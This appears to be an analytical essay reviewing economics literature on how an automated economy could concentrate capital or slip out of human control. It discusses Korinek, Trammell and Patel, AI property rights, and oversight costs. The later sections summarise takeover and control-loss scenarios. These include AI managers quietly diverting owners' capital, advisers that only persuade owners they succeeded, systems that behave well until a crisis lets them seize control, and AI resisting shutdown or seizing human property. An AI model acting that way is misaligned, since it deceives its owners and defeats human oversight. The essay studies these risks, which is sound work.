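Production can continue without human customers if firms keep buying one another's output in order to expand. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models this by treating people and machines alike. Both absorb resources, which they use to maintain themselves and to multiply, and both supply labour. Economists usually call the resources consumption when people absorb them and investment when machines do, but in Korinek's equations the two work in the same way. His simplest production function is

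Y = T^α × (A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is a fixed supply of land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are how much work each person and each machine does, and α is the share of income that goes to land. People and machines each have a subsistence level, the amount of output that keeps their numbers steady. Their numbers grow when they get more than this and shrink when they get less, as people die out or machines wear out.

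As an example, set T at 1 and α at one half. A person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output a year. A machine does four units of work and also needs one unit of output. The economy can then settle in any of these states, among others:

| People (millions) | Machines (millions) | Output (millions of units) | People's share of land income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 100% |
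| 1 | 2 | 3 | 56% |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | none |

The last three rows lie on what Korinek calls the Malthusian frontier, where the economy can support more people only by supporting fewer machines. The second row has the most people. Machines there earn exactly their upkeep, and people receive everything else. A person's work covers a quarter of what she needs to live, and income from land covers the rest. The bottom row has no people and twice the output of the second. Machines do all the work and use up everything they produce.

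Korinek concludes that the economy does not need humans to provide demand. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek adapts Lincoln to describe an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Such machines would not have to be conscious or enjoy anything to absorb resources.

He also proves that if machines keep getting more productive, the value of human work and the number of people both tend to zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the income from land, if machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that human goods require, or if machines cannot do without something that only people can make.

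The model assumes that the human population rises and falls with income, which poorly describes rich countries today, where people do not have more children whenever their pay rises. This flaw weakens the second row more than the last, because people who cannot afford food still die. More importantly, the model does not explain why anyone would let machines, or the firms that run them, take the income from land. It proves that an economy without people could keep running, but not that one is likely to arise.

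### Mines, steel and robots

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined how an economy without human customers might arise. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the company. Eventually the company's batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials, and the supply chain no longer ends with a human customer.

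His smallest example has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. If a robot contains one tonne of steel and digs enough ore for two tonnes before it wears out, both companies can double in size with every generation of robots, even if no person wants steel.

Alexander doubts that anyone would set up such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on, so every firm should ultimately exist because of something a person wanted. He thinks a loop could form by accident, and mentions two bidding algorithms that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This precedent is weak because the algorithms only set a price and didn't have to produce anything. His worry about long supply chains is more plausible.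 If each of a hundred firms serves its customer slightly badly, the hundredth may do something no person at the other end would want.

*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply to Alexander, objects that robots cannot multiply without human approval if humans own the raw materials. The owners would want payment, and whatever they bought with it would tie production to human wants again. This is a good answer as long as people own the raw materials and courts enforce their claim.

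Loops might also spread by a kind of natural selection. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants" that copy themselves too readily. If buyers cannot reliably tell them from machines that work properly, prices no longer direct resources to where people want them.

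### What GDP would show

GDP would not reveal such a change, because it counts a robot sold to a mine the same way as a car sold to a family. If the steel and robot companies were the whole economy, GDP would grow as fast as they did, and all of it would be investment. "Ghost GDP" is a misleading name for what firms spend on expansion, because that money does circulate among firms.

The split between consumption and investment is more informative than the total. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, relabelled consumption in the US accounts as human absorption and investment as machine absorption. In the second quarter of 2018, human absorption was 68% of GDP, machine absorption was 18%, and government spending, which he treats as shared, was 17%. The three add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported.

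Both labels are rough. Investment includes new houses, which people live in, but Korinek warns that most of what AI systems absorb counts as an ordinary business expense, not as investment. Most investment also eventually serves consumers, as a bakery's new oven does. It would be more worrying if investment took a growing share of output for decades without any later rise in consumption.

So far, household consumption has kept its share of the US economy, at about 68% of GDP in late 2025. AI spending is much smaller, even in Citrini's imagined boom, where the largest cloud companies spend $150 to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. That would be $600 to $800 billion a year, or 2.7 to 3.6% of what American consumers now spend.

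### Competition for land and energy

People could live comfortably beside an economy that expanded for its own sake if the supply of everything they needed grew with it, but the supply of land does not grow. Korinek identifies the scarcity of inputs that nobody can reproduce as the mechanism that endangers humanity.

In the 1,000-fold example, people end up with only 1% of all spending. Suppose people and machine-run firms each spend 5% of their budgets on land. Rents rise until demand for land equals the supply, and each bidder gets land in proportion to what it spends. People therefore hold 1% of the land, despite being ten times richer. The result would be the same if everyone spent 20%, because bids and rents would both be four times as high.

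People can hold more land if they spend a larger fraction of their budgets on it than firms do. If people account for 1% of all spending, and they spend 30% of their budgets on land while firms spend 3%, people hold about 9% of the land. If they originally used 40% of all land for farms and towns, each hectare would now have to provide between four and five times as much food and housing for them to live as before. If they held only 1% of the land, each hectare would have to provide 40 times as much.

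Taller buildings and stacked greenhouses could supply part of this, and cheap robots would make both easier to build. But stacked greenhouses replace sunlight with lamps, so they save land by using energy, which machines also need. In his lecture, Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices and notes that food takes a lot of energy to produce. If a family's income rises tenfold while land and energy prices rise 1,000-fold, the family can eat as before on the same share of its budget only if technology cuts the land and energy used for each meal by 99%. If technology improves more slowly, the family has to give up other things first, and eventually food or space.

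Farmland rents might rise much less if machines expanded elsewhere. Wheat needs water and decent soil, while solar plants and data centres can be built in deserts. This is Korinek's second exception, and it may hold for a long time.

Data centres already compete with people for electricity. A new one can raise its neighbours' bills if it opens before anyone has built the power stations and lines to supply it. It can also lower them if the grid has spare capacity, because another large customer then shares the fixed costs. A rise in local prices would be evidence of competition, but only weak evidence about the long run, since companies can build more power stations within years, whereas the supply of land is fixed. Korinek suggests that rising land prices in Silicon Valley are consistent with more resources going to machines. This is also weak evidence, because well-paid engineers and strict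 limits on building would have raised those prices anyway.

Tenants who have lost their wages are in the most danger, so Korinek considers reserving land for people or guaranteeing them a subsistence income. Landowners would gain from the same rents that hurt tenants. If people owned all the land and minerals, and owners of natural resources kept their present share of world income, about 5%, people would receive at least that share however large the machine economy became. Their share of spending could fall to 1% only if they reinvested most of that income or sold the land.

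## Who comes to own the capital

Even if people own the entire economy, ownership can be concentrated among very few of them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation will lead to this concentration unless governments redistribute heavily. Almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save the most and invest best for the long run. The economy would then produce what these owners want.

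Piketty made a similar argument about capitalism as a whole. He argued that rich people save a larger fraction of their income than poor people and earn higher returns, so their share of all wealth tends to grow. Trammell and Patel think his argument was wrong while capital needed workers, but will be right once machines can replace them. They make no claim about when that will happen or how long growth will last afterwards.

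### How patient savers pull ahead

Under full automation, an owner's capital grows each year by her reinvestment rate times her net return. Suppose everyone earns a net return of 30%. One group starts with 1% of all capital and reinvests 90% of its return, so its capital grows by 27% a year. Everyone else reinvests 50% and grows by 15%. The first group gains 12 percentage points a year on the others and draws level after t years, when

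e^(0.12 × t) = 99

The first group, which starts with 1% of the capital, owns half of it after about 38 years if returns compound continuously, or 46 if they compound once a year. By then everyone else is about 310 times as rich as at the start, but their share of the capital has fallen from 99% to half. At a return of 3%, the first group needs about 383 years to reach half.

| | Start | Groups level | Later |
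|---|---|---|---|
| Patient group's share of capital | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Years at a 30% return | 0 | 38 | 77 |
| Years at a 3% return | 0 | 383 | 766 |
| Size of the economy compared with the start | 1 | 620 times | almost 10 million times |
| Fraction of net output that people consume | 50% | 30% | 10% |

If the patient savers start with 1% of the capital, the economy grows about 620-fold before they own half, whether the return is 3% or 30%. Concentration therefore depends on total growth, and a high return lets that growth happen within one working life. Getting from 50% to 99% would take so much more growth that land or energy would probably run short first, so predicting that the savers will own almost everything is a much stronger claim than predicting that they will own most of it. But they may start with far more than 1%. If they start with 20%, they own half in under 12 years, when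 the economy is only nine times its original size.

Unequal returns have the same effect. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, probably because big funds can hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If both groups reinvest 70% of their returns, but the first earns 33% and the second 30%, the first group takes about 220 years to go from owning 1% of the capital to owning half. In these examples, unequal saving shifts ownership much faster than unequal returns do.

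Piketty's best-known formula is r > g, meaning that the return on capital is higher than the economy's growth rate. Piketty (2025) stresses in a footnote to *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* that this gap alone cannot explain very concentrated wealth, and that the rich must also save more or earn more. For example, under full automation the economy grows more slowly than the return whenever owners consume anything, but if everybody reinvested the same fraction at the same return, nobody's share would change.

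Most people in the example end up with far higher living standards. Anyone who starts with some capital can consume 310 times as much after 38 years, apart from things in fixed supply such as land. A person who starts with no capital still has none, unless someone gives her some. People's share of resources falls from a half to 30%, because patient owners turn more of the output into new machines. Those machines serve living people only if someone eventually consumes what they make, or if their owners want accumulation for its own sake.

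The economy also serves people less equally. If the patient group makes up 1% of the population and its members start with average wealth, they are 99 times as rich, on average, as other people by the time the two groups own equal amounts. Shoppers might hardly notice, because the others still do 83% of the consuming at that point and shops cater mainly to them. But the patient group makes 64% of the new investment, so it has more influence over what the economy will be able to produce next.

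The majority could change course only if its votes still counted for more than the minority's wealth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doesn't regard unequal wealth as a problem in itself. He would happily take a thousandfold rise in his own wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he accepts one good reason to fear inequality, which is that great wealth soon becomes power.

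### Who owns capital now

Full automation would start from whatever distribution of income and wealth exists when it arrives. In the US, wealth is already much more unequal than income, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75 compared with 0.42. (Trammell first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a report by the bank UBS, and lowered it after UBS took the report offline.) If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

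People do not hold the same mix, however. Shares in companies are much more concentrated than wealth as a whole, and they are what automation is most likely to make more productive. Trammell and Patel give these figures for publicly traded shares held by American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Fraction of shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

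Inequality between these four groups alone gives a Gini coefficient of 0.90, and any inequality within each group raises it further. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Trammell and Patel expect incomes to settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95 even if everyone then saved the same fraction, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. Differences in saving and returns would push it higher.

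About half of what the poorest half of Americans own is real estate, usually part or all of a home. A house isn't used to make chips, robots or electricity, and little of its value comes from land that could be used for something else. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People pay for the building, which wears out, and for being near other people and their jobs. A family without wages would still benefit a lot from having a house to live in, but the house would not give them a growing share of the economy.

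The gap between countries could also stop closing. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If capital no longer needed workers, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but these resources earn only a small share of world income, and many of their owners live abroad. In South Africa, foreigners own about half of the natural resources.

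### Risk and the Kelly rule

Owners also differ in how much risk they take. The Kelly rule sets the fraction of wealth to put into a risky investment so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. In practice, this gives the fastest growth over the long run with typical luck.

Suppose an investment either doubles or halves each year, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. The investment gains 25% a year on average. An investor who puts in all her wealth each year has the highest average wealth, but only because a few such investors get extremely lucky. One good year and one bad year leave her where she began (2 × 0.5 = 1). An investor who puts in half her wealth each year, as the Kelly rule recommends in this case, gains 50% in a good year and loses 25% in a bad one. One of each multiplies her wealth by 1.125 (1.5 × 0.75), which is growth of about 6% a year. An investor who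 puts in a quarter gets about 4.6% a year. After a century with equal numbers of good and bad years, the first investor has what she started with, the second has 361 times as much, and the third has 88 times as much.

Trammell and Patel use a mathematical result about investors who follow this rule. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction and can choose from the same investments, and at least some people roughly follow the rule. Over time, the probability that those people own at least 99% of the world's wealth, or any other share short of all of it, approaches 1. The result predicts who will end up with the wealth, but it gives no reason to prefer that much risk, and a person who would hate to lose half her savings is right to take less.

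The result also doesn't establish how quickly Kelly investors gain wealth. In the example, if they start with 1% of all wealth and everyone else invests a quarter of their wealth each year, Kelly investors typically need more than 300 years to own half. Risk-taking therefore looks less important than saving over the few decades that extraordinary growth might last, unless the available investments are much riskier than the one in the example.

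Wages used to give large families a way to gain influence, since more children meant more workers. If income comes only from capital, more children divide an inheritance into smaller pieces. Trammell and Patel therefore expect capital to end up with patient investors who start rich, not with groups that have high birth rates.

### What has broken up fortunes until now

Some people have long wanted to accumulate capital without limit, yet they do not already own the world. In Patel's interview, Trammell says that their fortunes kept dissipating because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Patel adds that children are often worse at managing capital than the parents who built it up. Before index funds, even careful heirs could easily miss the few companies that produced most of the later growth.

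New fortunes also overtook old ones because money could not reliably buy talent. Jeff Bezos had far more money than Elon Musk and founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Musk founded SpaceX, but SpaceX pulled ahead. Much of each year's growth comes from small young firms that take customers from established ones, and part of the gain goes to founders and early employees who may have started with little. Under full automation, an investor could run as many copies of the best AI engineer or entrepreneur as she could pay for. The AI entrepreneurs would be capital too, so their gains would go to their owners.

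Wages also spread wealth between generations. Young people save from their pay, and the capital they build up raises the pay of the next generation. Without wages, a young person would have only what her parents or the government gave her. If people lived much longer and kept their wealth until they died, someone might be relatively poor for most of her life and then inherit enormous wealth in her last two or three decades. A family that spent its fortune would have almost no way of earning it back.

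Piketty argues that politics and institutions determine inequality more than technology does. He attributes a long movement towards equality since the late 18th century to revolutions, labour movements, wars and financial crises. He also gives a large role to progressive income taxes, whose top rates reached 80 to 90% in the biggest economies for much of the 20th century.

Full automation would end wages and the chance to get rich by founding a company, but legislatures could still tax. Trammell and Patel predict what happens without redistribution, so the possibility of taxation casts more doubt on whether their prediction will come true than on their argument. The prediction also depends on AI making the world so stable that wars and other shocks no longer break up fortunes, a level of stability the world has never had.

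### Trusts and foundations that never spend down

A founder who doesn't trust her heirs can put her fortune into a family trust that pays them an income but stops them from spending the capital quickly. The fee tail, which most Western countries abolished one to two centuries ago, went further and kept land in the family by barring heirs from selling it. Trammell and Patel expect demand for such arrangements to grow because one careless heir could do permanent damage. AI might also make them stricter, since an AI trustee may be easier to commit to a policy than a human one.

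Foundations face a limit that family trusts usually do not. US law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that spends only this minimum does not grow at a 5% return, but at a 30% return it grows by 25% a year, reinvesting 83% of what it earns. To grow no faster than the ordinary owners in the saving example, it would have to spend 15% of its assets each year.

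A long-lived foundation could raise living standards, for example by paying for medicine. But it serves a purpose its founder chose, perhaps centuries earlier, and if living people come to want something else, they may have no right to redirect the money. A large economy of such foundations would therefore do badly on the fourth test, whether people can still change its course. The foundations would still be vulnerable to changes in the law. Legislatures abolished the fee tail, and they could raise the minimum payout or limit how long a trust may last.

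### Owners that are not human

The patient saver in these examples could be an organization rather than a person. A company can own land, machines and other companies, and it has no need to consume anything itself. People usually own its shares, directly or through funds, so someone has a claim on its profits. A foundation, however, has no shareholders. If foundations owned firms, AI systems ran the firms and trustees approved whatever the systems proposed, capital could accumulate without any living person having a claim on it. Companies that owned most of one another's shares could come close to the same result. Neither arrangement requires a law that lets AI own anything, although trustees and directors would still answer to courts, so people would keep some formal control.

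AI systems cannot own property today, because the law treats them as the property of the companies that make them, with no legal rights or duties. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this arrangement is dangerous once AI systems match human abilities and have goals that partly conflict with ours. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system can't achieve its goals if it is switched off, so it has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it.

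Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. For example, peace might be worth 3 to each side and mutual attack 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so attacking always brings 1 more than holding back. If the two sides can also trade, and all their future trade is worth 5 to each, peace is worth 8, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4.

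They therefore propose letting such systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might, for instance, give an AI system computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Threatening AI systems with punishment would achieve little, because they already expect people to switch them off. AI systems would find it hard to trust a right not to be switched off, since people could withdraw it later. Such a right also creates no new wealth for the two sides to share.

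Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Trade also has to remain worth more than what the stronger side could take by force. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage in some work for longer than many expect. They acknowledge that these rights would not prevent every catastrophic conflict.

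Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights. It compares company-owned AI systems to serfs, who have little reason to work hard or invent things when someone else keeps the gains. One study it cites found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%. Even if AI systems consumed half of all resources, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If the rights raised growth from 20% to 25% a year, that would take 17 years.

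The comparison with serfs applies only to AI systems that have goals of their own and work less when they cannot pursue those goals. A system that reliably does what its owner asks needs no wages. The calculation also assumes that the AI systems' share stops at half. If it rose to 90%, the economy would have to be ten times as large to leave people equally well off. The Windfall Trust article proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems hold them, to address worries about inequality. This proposal assumes that people can still collect the tax.

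Zvi mainly objects that Trammell and Patel take human ownership for granted. He finds their conclusion obviously correct given their assumptions, but he doubts the assumptions. They consider charitable trusts as growing owners of capital but leave out AI systems. He thinks AI systems would end up owning all capital if the law let them own any, and he expects they would have great trouble doing business at all if it didn't. He also thinks AI systems might respect one another's property while seizing humans' property, as stronger groups have often done to weaker ones.

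To test part of this with the saving example, suppose an AI system starts with 0.01% of all capital and reinvests its whole return of 30%. It would overtake the ordinary savers after about 61 years. It would take more than 150 years to catch up with the patient human savers, who reinvest 90%, and growth would almost certainly have hit physical limits long before that. If the system earned 40% while people earned 30%, it would catch up with the patient savers in about 35 years. An AI owner might also spend part of its return on its own goals, which would slow it down.

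AI systems would therefore not quickly displace human owners of capital through saving alone. Zvi's prediction holds only if AI systems earn more for themselves than for human clients, or take property by force or fraud. Trammell and Patel assume that, at least eventually, everyone with the same budget can buy equally good AI investment advice. If that is true, rich human savers could keep up with AI savers for a long time. Zvi has a stronger case against the assumption that courts would keep enforcing human property claims once people were useless to the economy and the army. Even Trammell and Patel do not expect present property rights to survive unchanged, since they propose a heavy tax on capital.

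### Whether the rich would keep saving

Imas doubts that many people want capital for its own sake. In Patel's interview, he argues that once people have enough comfort, they usually seek admiration, as the industrialists who built libraries did. Spending on status lowers an owner's reinvestment rate, and some of it pays for human work. If the patient group in the example began to reinvest only 50%, like everyone else, its share of capital would stop rising but would not fall, so the inequality that had already built up would remain.

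Trammell answers that a few exceptions are enough, because people who always want more capital save the most and come to account for most spending. Such a person might want to explore space, spread a religion or create vast numbers of happy beings. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires dancers and martial arts instructors but leaves most of his wealth in Meta, where it helps pay for data centres. Competition for status may even increase saving, if the size of a fortune impresses people or if rivals need ever more money to outdo each other in politics.

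Satiation can also either speed or slow the concentration of wealth. Piketty gives running out of things to buy as a typical reason why the rich save more than the poor. A satiated owner may also leave her fortune alone to grow. Satiation would slow concentration only if it led the rich to give more away or consume more. The observed habits of the rich support Trammell here, although so far those habits have ended when each person died.

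The return on saving may be lower than it looks if capital goods keep getting cheaper. Trammell imagines a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year. The return is about 10,000% measured in robots. But if each robot's price falls by 99% relative to a ballet ticket over the same year, the owner can buy only as many tickets as before, so her return measured in tickets is zero. Owners who mainly want human services would then gain nothing by saving.

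Falling prices do not change who owns the robots. If the two groups kept their saving habits, the patient group would still own half of all capital after 38 years, but that half would buy less of other people's time. How much this helps people without capital again depends on whether new products keep buyers wanting machine-made goods.

### Whether capital takes all the income

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but objects that Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that it would reach 100%. Labour's share can reach zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital grows forever and leaves wages behind. For capital to grow forever, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and still reward its owner for waiting.

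That condition may be hard to meet when technology changes quickly. Albrecht suggests that savers require a return of 3 to 5% a year to put off spending, and that cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it. Capital would then have to earn at least 33% a year before depreciation, however much of it already existed. If the return fell below that, people would stop adding capital, and its share might settle at 60, 70 or 80%.

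The 33% is probably too high for the whole economy, since buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. And when a chip loses value because a better one has appeared, the owner can invest her next dollar in the better one. But Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not by itself lead to an economy without wages, and that decades could pass between the two.

His objection concerns how workers and owners divide income, but even if it is right, capital can still become concentrated among fewer owners. Suppose some savers are content with a 3% net return and others require 5%. The more patient savers keep adding capital until the return falls to 3%. The others find that too low and gradually spend what they have. Eventually the most patient savers own all the capital, even if the economy has stopped growing and workers still earn wages.

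## Whether owners keep control when AI systems manage their capital

People can own capital without deciding how it is used. The patient savers in the earlier example might own half of all factories, but somebody still has to choose what the factories make, whom they buy from and how much profit they pay out. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means judged that hired managers, rather than owners, already controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside banking. These manager-controlled companies held 58% of the combined wealth of the 200, and most of them had so many shareholders that none held enough votes to influence decisions.

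If a shareholder who owns a thousandth of a company monitors its managers, she does all the work and gets a thousandth of the benefit. An index investor, who holds a small piece of every firm so that her wealth grows with the whole economy, has even less reason to study any one of them. Owners therefore rely on other protections. They pay managers partly in shares, auditors inspect the accounts, courts punish theft, and an outside investor can buy a badly run company and dismiss its managers. These protections work only if someone outside the firm roughly understands what happens inside it.

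AI managers could reduce the old problem of managers putting their own interests ahead of the owner's. Human managers want high salaries, prestige and an easy life, and an AI system need not pursue any of these. An owner could also test the system on thousands of hypothetical decisions before trusting it with real ones, which no human chief executive would agree to. But if the tests miss a fault, every copy of the system will have it, and the system will make decisions faster than the owner can follow.

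### What a small diversion does to ownership

Suppose all capital, including any that managers divert, earns a net return of 30% a year, compounded continuously, and managers divert 5% of that return to ends the owners did not choose. They might build up reserves in subsidiaries that shareholders cannot reach, or pay for projects that only make their own firm bigger. Total capital grows at 30% a year and the owners' capital at 28.5%, so the owners' share halves in about 46 years. At a return of 3%, it halves in about 462 years.

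As with patient saving, what matters is total growth:

owners' share = G^(−d)

Here G is how many times larger the economy has become, and d is the fraction of the return that managers divert.

| Fraction of return diverted | Owners' share after 1,000-fold growth | Years until their share halves, at a 30% return | Years until it halves, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 231 | 2,310 |
| 5% | 71% | 46 | 462 |
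| 10% | 50% | 23 | 231 |
| 20% | 25% | 12 | 116 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 | 46 |

A 5% diversion is less alarming than the 46-year figure makes it seem. After 46 years, the economy would be about a million times its original size, and the owners would be about 500,000 times richer. Land or energy would almost certainly run short long before the economy grew that much.

In this example, the diverted share of capital grows faster if owners consume some of their income. If they spend a fifth of what reaches them while managers reinvest everything they divert, the diverted capital equals the owners' capital after about 24 years, when the economy is about 520 times its original size. Diversion might also rise above 5% as firms become harder for outsiders to understand.

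On the other hand, owners lose their share of capital only if the wealth that managers divert stays out of their reach and keeps growing. If managers spend it on private jets or lose it on bad projects, the economy grows more slowly, but the owners still own all the capital that remains.

### Why firms would delegate anyway

A worried owner could insist that people make the important decisions, but her firm would be slower than its rivals. If a customer wants a price within a second, a firm loses the order if its sales manager has to approve each offer. People also cannot keep up with the number of decisions. At ten minutes each, a manager can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If the firm's AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day, reviewing them all would take 209 managers.

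Even an owner who knows that her AI managers divert money may prefer not to check them. Suppose capital returns 30% a year, human checking prevents all diversion but costs 5% of that return, and unchecked AI managers divert 3% of it. An owner's capital then grows by 28.5% a year with checking and 29.1% without. If every owner skips checking, their combined share of the economy halves in about 77 years, although each is richer than if she had checked. They are worse off only on the fourth test, whether people can still change the economy's course, and no market price reflects that loss.

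In this example, owners would pay for checking if they believed the diversion had passed 5%. Even under competition, then, diversion can persist up to roughly the cost of preventing it. It may also go much higher, because owners can react only to the diversion they know about.

### Wealth on paper

Christiano, whose 2014 essays raised the question of who would direct an automated economy, described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how owners might lose control without noticing. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, so it is easier to train a system to increase a person's wealth on paper than her real control over resources. In his scenario, people own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but eventually their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded. Regulators correct the failures they can see, but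 they too depend on measurements, and human influence fades without any obvious turning point.

Christiano calls this going out with a whimper. His essay also describes a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that helps them gain influence, then take control when a crisis lets them.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that depends less on any one system's goals. Software companies sell tools that advise managers on how to raise profits. Firms that let the software make the decisions close deals faster, so they grow at the expense of the others. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they can expand without buying anything from the rest of the economy. Critch calls this a production web. Its companies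 still have shareholders and boards, but the boards cannot follow the business well enough to tell whether it serves people or merely keeps them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for basic needs, and the companies are using up things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water.

The production web resembles Alexander's steel and robot companies, which also grew by trading with each other. Critch also explains why removing one bad company would not help. If a firm's directors slowed it down out of conscience, a rival would take its customers and its place in the web.

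This explanation is weaker when the same people own all the rivals. Someone with shares in every firm loses little when one slows down and the others take its business, so she has no financial reason to want them to race. Index investors could in principle vote for restraint at every firm at once. But they also have the least reason of any owners to find out what each company is doing, and Critch's scenario requires only that they fail to act in time.

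### Landowners in an industrial economy

Owners have lost their economic importance before without anyone seizing their property. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, the British aristocracy dominated Parliament and owned much of the country's farmland, then the main form of capital. Aristocrats became a minor part of the economy over the next 100 to 200 years, even though they had seemed well placed to provide the enormous investment that factories, canals and railways needed.

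Most of the growth came from new firms in new industries. A manufacturer could borrow enough to build one mill and reinvest the profits in a second, without needing to sell shares to landowners. Landowners collected rent from the mills, but they could not charge what the sites were worth to the manufacturers because they knew what a field would yield in wheat but had little idea what a factory would earn there.

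Owners in an automated economy could face the same two problems. An index fund holds mainly publicly listed companies, so it misses young firms during their fastest growth. AI managers would also know far more than shareholders about what a new business could earn, so they could more easily keep some of the gains inside the firm.

The comparison has limits. The landed families declined partly because of cheap foreign grain from the 1870s and death duties from 1894. Some of them did invest in industry. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, paid for one of England's first great canals and became extremely rich. Most importantly, the manufacturers who overtook the landed families were people, who could legally keep what they earned. An AI system that founds a company does so on someone's behalf, unless the law comes to allow AI systems to own property. The history is therefore better evidence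 that other people could overtake today's owners than that machines could overtake people as a group. For machines to do so, the legal owners of the new firms would have to lose track of what those firms were doing.

### When checking becomes the scarce input

How likely owners are to lose track depends on how much checking they can afford. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this cost. AI takes over a task when it becomes cheaper than a worker's wage. People can check the result if the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. The cost is

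cost of checking = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience

A programmer learns within milliseconds whether her code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment, and whoever approved it remains responsible until then. An experienced checker can often foresee the outcome. More computing power keeps making automation cheaper, but it does not give people more time or experience.

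Suppose AI can profitably do 40% of all tasks, and people can afford to check 50%, including everything AI does. If computing power doubles, AI can do 80% of tasks. People can still afford to check only 50%, so they can't check the other 30% that AI does.

Automation can also make checking more expensive. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so if machines do that work, fewer junior staff become experts. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The remaining experts help train their replacements, because each correction they make becomes an example for the next AI system.

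If experience falls by a fifth, checking costs 25% more. In the example, if harder tasks take proportionally longer to check, the share of tasks that people can afford to check then falls from 50% to 40%, which leaves half of what AI does unchecked.

The next step is how far AI systems stray from what people intended. In the model, the degree to which they still follow those intentions (the authors call it alignment) settles at

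alignment = oversight ÷ (oversight + drift × gap)

Oversight is the fraction of human time spent steering and checking AI. The gap is the fraction of tasks AI can do minus the fraction people can check, which is now 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Drift is how quickly AI systems stray when nobody corrects them, and the example sets it at 1. If people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, alignment settles at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If they spend half their time on oversight, alignment settles at 56%.

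Work that is both unchecked and misaligned uses machines and energy without giving people what they wanted. In the example, half of AI's work is unchecked, so 40% of all AI work is wasted this way at 20% alignment, and 22% at 56% alignment. National accounts would still include most of this work in GDP, because it looks like ordinary output until the fault appears. Code can pass every test and still contain a security hole, and a fund can report steady profits while it takes hidden risks. Catalini and colleagues call the end state a Hollow Economy, in which measured activity grows very fast while people get less from it and have less control over it.

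They also ask whether this would be a loss. Their measure of welfare gives a weight between 0 and 1 to whatever the AI systems do with these resources. A weight of 0 means the systems are parasites, and a weight of 1 means they are humanity's heirs, in which case even the end of human consumption could be acceptable. Such an economy might be valuable in some other way, but it would no longer serve human preferences.

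In the model, a firm might knowingly use AI that it cannot check because doing so saves the wage now, while much of the damage falls later or on other people. But Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how large the drift or the gap would be, and they treat wages and checking budgets as fixed. Checking budgets would rise if people paid much more for reliable work, or if the law made firms pay for the harm they caused.

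Markets also expose some bad measurements on their own. Catalini and colleagues mention Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses until its house-buying business collapsed in 2021. The overvaluation came to light because Zillow had to resell the houses. Automated firms that sell mainly to each other might go longer without such a test.

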